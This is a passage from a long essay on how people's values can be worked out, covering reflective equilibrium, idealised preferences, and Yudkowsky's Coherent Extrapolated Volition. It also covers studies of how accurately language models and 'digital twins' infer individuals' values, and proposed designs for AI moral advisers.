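This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a first reaction to a case as solid evidence. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* replies that the argument from order effects to unreliable judgements leads to an untenable conclusion on any plausible reading. An order effect may also reflect learning. People who rated Switch first had not yet read Push, which might have given them a good reason to change their rating. Someone using reflective equilibrium would go back and reconsider Switch, and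 the order effect might then disappear. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because participants rated each case only once.

The principles people endorse are a better test, because by that stage everyone has read the same cases, though in different orders. The evidence from this test is mixed. Both studies measured support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

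Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can include findings about order effects among their background theories. Someone who knows about these effects can go through the cases again in a different order and distrust any judgement that changes. The philosopher Peter Singer finds this sort of reply too easy, because a method that can accommodate every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely accepts this charge, but points out that the method still forbids declaring any class of judgements beyond revision in advance. Reordering the cases seems like sound advice to me, though simply telling people to reflect was evidently not enough.

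### Which steps an AI system can take over

Recent work has applied reflective equilibrium to language models. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) compares reflective equilibrium with constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. He thinks the two are similar in structure, but that constitutional AI lacks an important part of reflective equilibrium because conflicts with particular judgements do not change the principles. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a version of reflective equilibrium that runs on language models, and links it to more accurate and truthful answers. This is encouraging for questions whose answers researchers can check, but the nurse's question is harder to check and concerns her values rather than the model's.

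An AI adviser could still help her with much of the procedure. It could collect judgements from her past conversations and ask her about them again on another day, since a conflict between two judgements means little if one of them was a slip. It should also keep her original words, because it can't stay faithful to her starting point without an accurate record, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that she might not notice if the record were wrong.

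A language model could also suggest principles she had never considered, and look up how patients like her father cope with a change of carer. It can examine far more combinations of commitments than she can, but even a computer has limits. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of a famous article on trolley cases. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or take no view, which gives about 850 billion possible sets of commitments.

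The assistant should ask the nurse about cases before it suggests principles. Once she has heard an attractive principle, she may judge new cases to fit it, and her judgements will no longer be an independent test of it.

The assistant can only find conflicts among the judgements it has collected, and it has usually chosen which cases to ask about. This makes spotting conflicts riskier to delegate than it seems, even though it looks like the safest step because whether two statements conflict is mostly a matter of logic. Suppose the assistant never mentions her colleague. In the formal model, the tie disappears. The principle that one child should live nearby now scores a perfect 1, the other scores 0.996, and the program concludes that she should stay. If the assistant asks about her colleague and her sister but not about her own duty to her father, the scores are reversed and the program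 concludes that she is free to go. Both results are possible even if every question is neutral and every inference is valid.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up suggests that the choice of cases affects real people too. They asked whether harming one person to help several others is better or worse when done face to face than when done less directly. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said face to face was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers were also more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect after reading Push (60%) than after reading Drop (50%), although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. The corresponding difference among philosophers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

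No selection of cases is completely neutral, but some precautions would help. The assistant could ask the nurse for cases of her own, and include some that favour each principle. It could repeat the exercise on another day with different cases in a different order. If she reached the same view both times, she would have more reason to trust it. If she didn't, the assistant could show her both results and what she would have to give up to accept each one.

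Which judgement to give up is the hardest decision to hand over to an assistant. On Moran's view, an assistant that made it for the nurse would only have predicted what she might conclude. Even someone who thinks of values as facts to detect should hesitate to hand it over, because the formal model could break the nurse's tie between the two equilibria only by chance. An assistant that presented one of them as her real values would hide the fact that it was picked by chance.

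## What a better-informed version of you would want

The nurse could work her judgements into a stable view this month and still regret it, because she doesn't know how quickly her father will get worse, or whether she would miss looking after patients once she was running a ward. She might instead ask what she would want if she knew these things and could think about them clearly. Those wants would be her *idealised preferences*, and some philosophers hold that they, rather than her actual preferences, determine what is good for her.

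### The case for idealising

Getting what you want can do you no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. The argument from cases like this runs roughly as follows:

1. People's actual preferences contain mistakes.
2. Better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning, would remove the mistakes.
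3. What is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, so once the mistakes have gone, there is no further standard for her preferences to meet.
4. What she would want under those conditions is therefore what is good for her.

Hardly anyone denies that people's preferences contain mistakes, and finding out more before deciding is sensible advice. Full-information theories make the more controversial claim that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed, with no further standard. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains the appeal of this view. If a person's good had nothing to do with her own motivations, it would be hard to see why she should take any interest in it.

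According to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's work, philosophers who idealise usually think that the ideal response makes something good, not that it detects a goodness that was already there. If you want to know the time, you ask someone with a good watch because her answer is more likely to match the actual time. These philosophers can't appeal to accuracy in this way, so they need another reason to prefer the informed person's answer to the ignorant person's.

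### What Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) illustrates its version of the theory with a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help, though he would find them distasteful.

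Railton imagines giving Lonnie complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. He calls the result Lonnie-Plus and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus would choose the clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie.

Lonnie-Plus may want something for Lonnie that he doesn't want for himself. He doesn't need more information, because he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to find out more. The losing squash player who has an urge to smash his opponent in the face is another example. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that a perfectly rational version of this player would walk over and shake hands. The actual player might hit the man if he walked over, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court instead.

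Railton also holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would choose them. Lonnie-Plus chooses them because he knows those facts. Railton compares this to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and is 20% confident that it will decay at a certain rate. Her confidence reflects the real probability but does not create it.

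Lonnie's case is easy, though, because he wants to feel better and is wrong only about which drink will help. The nurse could learn exactly how her father's illness will progress and still have to decide how much weight to give her own career.

### Comparing whole lives

Critics have questioned whether anyone could have full information. The nurse's better-informed self must know what each life would be like to live before she can say which would be best for her. The earlier *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that perhaps no single point of view can take in all these lives. Written reports would not be enough, because some things have to be experienced. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, someone who has lived in many different ways cannot know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never heard of the alternatives.

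The improved self could perhaps forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that someone flooded with memories of so many conflicting lives could judge them well. He also worries about the advice the improved self would give. Once used to perfect knowledge, she might see her old life much as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and think it not worth living.

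*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) starts with choices such as a religious life or a secular one, and a life in the arts or one in business. Whichever a person chooses, she will develop particular loves and hates and come to value some of what that life contains. The same information can also affect people differently, so a timid person and a bold one who learn the same facts about a dangerous expedition may want opposite things. Someone therefore has to choose what the fully informed person is like, since that can't be decided by adding more information.

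One reply is that nobody needs to compare every possible life. The nurse has two main options, and she could learn a lot about both by spending two weeks in the new city and talking to people who have nursed a dying parent. Railton can also accept that if an improved self finds several options equally appealing, they are equally good for the person. He regards such ties as harmless.

This seems enough to defend asking what a *better*-informed nurse would want, but not to defend the theory, which needs a stopping point. If full information is impossible, the theory needs some other reason to stop at one amount of information rather than another, and two sensible stopping points might lead to different advice for her.

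### Which improvements count

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had leaned towards the idealising view himself, argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that even if the improved self knew everything, this would correct only some of the mistakes that people care about. He lists eight cases in which someone's attitudes seem to be in error. Only one involves a straightforward mistake about the facts the person is acting on. In that case, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot.

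The other cases are less simple. A woman feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. A man is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, although he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Another woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Correcting these people means favouring one of their attitudes over another. It isn't obvious why vivid imagination should improve the man's judgement more than a cool head would. Watson also objected to Frankfurt that a wish not to have a desire is itself only a desire.

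Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her idealised self is an egoist if full information includes reading the novel, but if she regards it as a kind of brainwashing, she will leave it out and get a different answer. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but that doesn't settle whether it had.

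A person could appeal to her own standards for good reflection. But people are often as torn about how to decide as they are about what to do, and their standards may be mistaken too. For example, someone might believe he should settle his opinions early and ignore later evidence. Appealing instead to the standards he would use if he were better informed is circular, because his idealised self would have to choose the conditions that define it. Accepting any process that the resulting self approves of doesn't help either, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would presumably approve of the brainwashing.

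There may also be no natural point at which to stop idealizing the nurse. Carlsmith considers defining her good, in effect, as whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. But a hundred copies, or a billion years, would seem better still.

Different improvements may therefore lead to different versions of a person, much as one person may be able to reach several reflective equilibria. If the nurse learned about her father's fears before she learned about the new ward, she might end up with different priorities than if she had learned about the ward first.

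Defenders can reply that most useful ideas are vague. Some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald, and Carlsmith accepts that the improved selves might still agree on a lot. Hardly any of his own would devote their lives to eating bricks. Likewise, all the nurse's improved selves might refuse to leave her father without good care, even if half of them took the job. She can also take small steps she already approves of to improve her situation, such as sleeping properly and asking her father's doctor what to expect, and use each step to decide on the next.

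These replies suggest that idealised preferences are fairly good for ruling options out. They help much less when each remaining option appeals to some improved version of her.

### When the choice changes the chooser

Having a child can change the values a person would use to judge whether to have one. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. It is *personally* transformative if it changes what you care about most, which eating a durian rarely does. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

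In standard decision theory, a person estimates how good each outcome would be for her, multiplies that by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone considering a first child can't do this in the usual way, because she doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her and so can't estimate how good it would be by imagining it. And if her values will change, she has to decide whether to use the ones she has now or the ones she would have afterwards. For example, a woman who values her freedom might be right by her present values to remain childless, even though motherhood might have made her care much less about that freedom, so that having a child would have been right by her new values.

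Katherine, who was wondering about a second child, was in an easier position than a woman considering her first. She already knew what loving a child is like and had been through the biggest change. She still couldn't tell what she wanted, so her difficulty must have come from something else.

A common answer to Paul is that people can rely on evidence about others. If most people like you are glad they became parents, you probably would be too. Paul replies that you may not be typical, and that choosing only on this evidence would mean setting aside your own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of your life. She suggests choosing instead based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

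The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has also shown that being glad about a decision later is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it. This doesn't show that she was right not to wait, because people tend to become attached to whatever life they have, and she would probably have loved a child born ten years later just as much.

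Paul's cases pose a problem for idealised preferences because the improved self has to know what parenthood is like. Anyone who knows this from experience may have acquired a parent's values, and so may not be a neutral judge between life with children and life without them. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should give some weight to their past, present and possible future values. That seems more sensible than letting one self decide, but the chooser still has to set the weights.

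The nurse's choice may be transformative too. If she looks after her father until he dies, she may stop caring about promotion, and if she runs a ward for five years, she may wonder why she hesitated. Since she might approve of either choice afterwards, her future approval would help her very little in deciding between them.

### A machine to work out what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should calculate something like idealised preferences for all of humankind. He was trying to decide what goal such a system should have, and he wanted to avoid a list of moral rules that its programmers might get wrong. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's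 sense, is for box B.

To *extrapolate* someone's volition is to work out what they would want after certain improvements. Yudkowsky names four:

- **Knowing more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method if he thought for another week.
- **Being more the people we wish we were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include killing Steve.
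- **Having grown up further together.** The system should predict how people would influence each other, not how each would develop in a padded cell.

In principle, the system would model each person's mind and estimate how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought for a year, or matured for fifty years. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, which is what *coherent* refers to. Because this isn't a simple majority vote, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

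Yudkowsky expected many extrapolations to be unreliable and named three of the difficulties. The nurse's volition has *spread* if she might go either way after reflecting, depending on chance or on things nobody can calculate. It has *muddle* if she would regret her choice whether she took the job or stayed. Its *distance* is how hard the extrapolated result would be to explain to her now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, but at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

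He wanted the system to be much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If people's distant future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand now, that might not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When what people would want is too unpredictable or contradictory, the system should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

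This answers some objections to idealising. Yudkowsky does not assume a single end point, and he says that people's wishes should not be made to agree if they don't. He also saw the danger of circularity, since you can't ask what a wiser version of you would mean by "wiser" without some idea of wisdom to start from. His solution was to begin with a rough definition and let the extrapolated people revise it. But different starting definitions might, as he admits, lead to different stable results, and the programmers would choose where to start. The paper describes what the system should aim for but not how to build it.

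Yudkowsky recommends far more restraint in ordinary life. Someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

### Predicted and performed reflection

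Even a perfect extrapolation might not have authority over the actual person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This improved self admits that he can't explain the appeal and that the patterns are probably not conscious. Yet he tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same improvements, but it is hard to say whether the improved self has seen something precious or turned into an alien. Loeb's worry about alienation applies here too, because the actual person has little reason to care about a good she can't recognise.

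A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as judges.

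This does not make every refusal reasonable. If the nurse ignored her improved self because she didn't want to hear her father's prognosis, she would be avoiding the facts. Carlsmith also concedes that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary. His argument is most convincing when more information can't settle the question and the person still has to decide which of her attitudes should prevail.

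Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the nurse would decide to stay after a year of careful thought, and tells her so. Whether she has reason to accept this without doing the thinking depends partly on the kind of question she faces. Fred should take box B as soon as he learns the diamond is there, because reflection could add nothing to that. The nurse's case is closer to Fred's if her year of thought would mostly uncover facts about her father or feelings she already has.

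Otherwise, the prediction is evidence about her values, and its strength depends on the kind of reflection it describes. If she would spend the year talking to her father and testing her principles against other cases, the conclusion she would reach deserves a lot of weight. An equally accurate prediction that a novel would turn her into an egoist gives her no reason to become one. So she has to judge whether she trusts the process as well as whether the prediction is accurate.

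She can believe that she would end up putting her father first without having adopted that value yet, just as a man can predict that he will forgive his brother while he is still angry with him. On Moran's view of deliberation, nobody else can make up her mind for her. She could still decide based on the prediction, and that might be sensible if the hospital wanted an answer by Friday. She would then be choosing to trust the prediction, and would be responsible for that choice.

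The year of thought would also have given her the reasons for her conclusion. Without them, she wouldn't know whether it still held if her sister came home. The AI could tell her the reasons too, but once she weighed them she would be reflecting, and she might reach a different conclusion. The AI's forecast is of what she would decide undisturbed, which may differ from what she would decide after hearing it. Railton notes a related difficulty, that giving someone the information needed to find out what she would want may change the wants being studied.

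Yudkowsky denied that his system would have any moral authority and said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He wanted people to keep inventing their own philosophies. Otherwise, he warned, they might one day ask what they would conclude and learn that they had no way left to reach a conclusion except by asking. If the nurse settled every question like this by having the assistant predict her answer, the correct prediction for the next one might be that she would ask the assistant.

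## How accurately AI can infer a person's values

How well an AI assistant can predict what the nurse would decide depends on how accurate its profile of her values is. Researchers usually test a profile by having the person fill in a questionnaire and counting how often the assistant gives the same answers. If the nurse rates tradition 2 out of 6 and the assistant predicts 5, they count that as the assistant's error. But she may have misread the question, or answered as the person she would like to be, so the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

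### What to check a profile against

A person's later choices are one alternative, and they have the advantage that she has to give something up to make them. But if the assistant predicts that family matters most to the nurse and she then takes the job, the profile may be wrong, or she may have acted against her values because the hospital pressed her for an answer.

Friends could give another opinion, and Vazire found that they judge some traits better than the person herself does. But a friend who has heard the same late-night complaints as the assistant could easily draw the same wrong conclusion.

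Researchers can also show the person her profile, with the evidence for it, and ask whether she accepts it. This works well for catching misread questions but less well for checking whether the profile is true, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given.

In recent work, researchers most often judge an AI system's accuracy against the person's own consistency. They ask her the same questions again after about two weeks, then compare how often the system matches her first answers with how often she does. This accounts for variation in her answers but doesn't show that they are true, since she could give the same flattering answer twice. Her consistency also isn't a strict upper limit on the system's score, because a program that always predicted her usual answer would match her answers more often than she repeats them.

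Whichever measure researchers use, they also need to know how well a program could score without any information about the person. Most people would probably rate being a dependable friend above being rich, so a program that gave everyone such typical answers could score quite well. An AI's high score is evidence that it has inferred something about an individual's values only if it is higher than that program's score.

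### A month of small talk

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested something close to what the nurse's assistant would have to do. Twenty people chatted with a bot called Day, which ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values. On average, each participant sent 159 messages in eight or nine chats over 24 days, on topics such as rodeos, chores and burnout.

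Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. It contains 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy". Participants rated how much each description was like them, from 1 to 6. A language model then filled in the whole questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only their chats.

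The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's own scores for the 19 values was about 0.58, where 1 would mean that both put the values in the same order.

The model clearly did better than rolling a die, which would match about 17% of the answers exactly and come within one point no more than half the time. The three headline figures don't compare the model with simply predicting typical answers, which would be much harder to beat. If people tend to rank values in a similar order, even a model that gave everybody the same ranking would achieve a positive correlation.

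Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa for each value, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the model does no better than it would with its answers shuffled among the participants. The average over all 19 values works out at about 0.25, so the model had apparently picked up something about individuals, but much less than you might assume from the figure of 63.6%. It did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). For the freedom to develop your own ideas, kappa was only 0.01, even though the model came within one point 74.6% of the time. Participants presumably gave similar answers, so the model could get close without telling them apart.

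Yun and colleagues recruited a small, unrepresentative sample through personal and professional contacts. All the participants were in their twenties, and many were starting a degree or a career, or moving to another country. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued directing their own lives and to underestimate how much they valued tradition, so it might do worse with older or more traditional people.

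Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) preferred the chart from their questionnaire. This is mild evidence for self-report, but some participants may have recognised their answers.

Some of the five who preferred the model's chart found fault with their own answers. One woman realised that she had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. So at least some of the disagreements that counted against the model probably came from errors in the questionnaire answers.

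In another part of the study, participants rated replies that a model had written on their behalf. On personal questions, they gave replies based on their chats an average of 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", compared with 4.62 for replies based on their questionnaire scores and 3.70 for replies based on random values. The ratings mixed tone with content, though, and a reply can sound like someone while misstating what they think. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly warns that a simulated person can seem plausible and personal without matching the real person's answers.

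### How ordinary conversation misleads a model

Some of the model's errors came from treating subjects a participant hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One participant, a doctoral student, gave a 5 for how important it was to him that his country is secure and stable. The model gave a 2 on his behalf, with the explanation that he didn't really think about this, when the subject had never come up.

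When he read this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He may have been right to reconsider, since his first answer could have been the one he thought a responsible citizen should give. But the explanation, though fluent, was not based on any evidence about his views on national security. Yun and colleagues see his doubt as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A person's agreement with an explanation therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that the profile was accurate.

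Another participant had never discussed national security either, but he and the model both gave it a 5. The model inferred its rating from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he thought the inference was fair.

The model also inferred too much from details. It gave one man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned having a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He had given himself a 5, and said the connection felt "super forced". A cheap lunch is very weak evidence of whether someone wants to be rich, because he could have chosen it to save money, because he was short of money, or because he likes kebabs.

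The model's answers to the three questions about wealth were inconsistent with one another, scoring −0.12 on a standard measure of consistency, compared with 0.60 for the participants' answers. Yun and colleagues suggest that the model distinguished between wanting money for what it can do, wanting to be rich and wanting to show off expensive things, whereas people who valued one of these generally valued them all.

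In other errors, the model mistook a feeling for a value. One woman had written, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." The model gave her a 6 for the importance of never being shamed by anyone, but she gave herself a 3 because she didn't really care what other people thought. Her remark was about how she felt about herself, while the question was about her public image. In Watson's terms, a person can be full of shame without giving much weight to avoiding it when she decides how to live. The model made a similar mistake about a man who enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot. It gave him a 5 for wanting power over people, but he gave himself a 2 and described his motive as curiosity.

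These examples fit the overall results. Weighted kappa was only 0.08 for the security of society, 0.07 for public image and 0.11 for wealth.

A few disagreements are harder to judge. One woman rated herself 5 for caring about nature, and the model rated her 2. After reading the model's explanation, she said she did care but was not doing much to help. The lower rating has some justification if a value should show up in what a person does, although a month of chat is a poor record of a person's actions.

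A nurse might tell her AI assistant a lot about her rota, her father and her bad nights but never mention that she is religious. The assistant may then conclude that religion doesn't matter to her and give her a very reasonable explanation of why.

### Copies of individuals

Other researchers have tested much larger samples by building what they call *digital twins*. They give a language model a lot of information about one person and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults, each of whom had talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours.

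In their original result, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This doesn't mean that the model had captured 85% of what makes each person different. In figures that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes from a later version, simulations based only on demographic facts, such as age and race, scored 74% by this measure, compared with 83% for those based on the interviews.

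A revised version of the study, which uses the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5, makes the comparison clearer. In this table, the last column sets the score for always giving the sample's most common answer at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Compared with people's own consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
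| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing someone's demographic group was therefore hardly better than knowing nothing about them, while having two hours of their own words clearly helped. The simulations with the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap to people's own consistency, a strong result but less striking than the 92% figure.

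*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built AI twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions. The twins predicted people's answers to held-back questions with 71.7% accuracy. That is 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when their own repeated answers were compared. But the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, and random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the same benchmark. The twins therefore closed only about 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's consistency with themselves.

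The twins also tended to be more sensible than the people they copied. Participants considered a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but would prevent a flu that had a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. Someone who refuses may feel that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or may simply distrust vaccines. If their twin accepts the vaccine because the risk of death is lower, it doesn't represent their view.

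### New questions and real money

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared their answers with their twins'. With partial credit for near misses, the results were:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
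|---|---|---|
| Everything the person had told the researchers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |

The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. It can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins with more information might answer 3 and 5. The second pair is in the right order, but all four answers are off by one point.

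Park and colleagues originally found a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. Peng and colleagues point out that this is a different test. A program can do well at it by learning which questions people generally answer with high numbers, without learning how one person differs from another.

The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they checked for this problem. Their best-informed simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time.

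The newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found at best modest performance. I suspect the questions matter more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interviews, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. A model seems to predict a person's answers fairly well when that person has already said something relevant, and otherwise to fall back on what people are generally like.

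*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personalities from their writing. It found that many models had a low average error, but their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. Such a model would serve someone with unusual traits poorly.

Giving a model more information may not solve the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the data from Toubia and colleagues to identify which earlier answers were relevant to each kind of prediction. A small language model predicted 62.3% of answers exactly when given this selected evidence, compared with 57.3% when given the whole transcript.

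Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulations could predict choices with real money at stake. Participants played five games in which they could share money with strangers, trust them or cooperate with them. None of the simulations predicted these choices more closely than a program that always predicted the sample average, and adding interviews and surveys did not help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. Five games are a narrow test, but a value profile should capture generosity and trust.

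### One person's moral judgements

Models can be very good at predicting what people in general think is wrong. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. But a model can match average ratings almost perfectly without being able to predict which of two people would object to a particular lie.

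High accuracy can be misleading when a program predicts an individual's judgments. *SOLAR* (2025) illustrates this with Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour. Two of the users judged a situation unacceptable less than 8% of the time. A program that always predicted "acceptable" would be right about them more than 92% of the time, but it would miss every case they objected to, which is where their values show most clearly. *SOLAR* therefore uses a score that gives equal weight to both verdicts, so such a program cannot score above 0.5 out of 1.

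A good test should also separate what a model learns about a person from what it would have predicted anyway. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes such a test, using data from 132 people who had each decided who should receive a kidney in 40 cases. The researchers ask a language model to predict 20 of a person's decisions, first with no information about the person and then after showing it the other 20. They also compare the model with simple programs fitted to the 20 decisions it was shown.

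People's answers in cases like these may reveal little that is specific to them. Boerstler and colleagues found that a person's repeated answers about who should get a kidney agreed with each other only slightly more than with other people's answers. A model could predict most people's answers to such questions by learning what people generally care about. Changes in a person's own answers partly hide what is specific to her.

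The nurse's assistant has less to work with than in any of these cases. It has no record of her choosing between her father and a job before, and she has mostly talked about them on bad nights. It could probably predict her opinion of a new rota much more reliably than it could judge whether she would be right to say yes to the hospital.

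## What an AI adviser should do with what it infers

The nurse's AI assistant has probably inferred some of her values correctly and others incorrectly, and she is still waiting for an answer. It could apply her values to the decision, question her about them, or tell her how they seem to be changing. Philosophers have proposed AI advisers that would do each of these, as well as a system that predicts the choices of patients who can no longer make their own. These proposals differ mainly in their assumptions about what is settled before the conversation starts.

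### Four designs

Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would help her decide. She enters her moral criteria, or answers questions that let the software work out rules for her, and it gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do." Experts would add some basic filters so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal.

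This adviser is modeled on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently, without emotion or self-interest. Giubilini and Savulescu's version takes its values from the user. Like Railton's Lonnie-Plus, it knows more than the person it advises, but it corrects her factual beliefs without trying to change her aims.

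*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a program that asks questions instead of making recommendations. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the idea as SocrAI. The user offers a tentative answer to a moral question, and the program looks for weaknesses in it, such as a false belief, a vague concept or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The aim is for the user to eventually reason better without the program. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda prefers this design, arguing that advisers that recommend the best course of action don't improve people's ability to decide for themselves.

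*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model called iSAGE that learns a person's values from her record. She chooses what to train it on, which could include her messages, questionnaire answers and behavioural data. When she asks for advice, it describes what the kind of person who made her past choices seems to care about most and would probably do now. It also gives its evidence and its level of confidence. Because people's values change, it looks for trends in her record as well.

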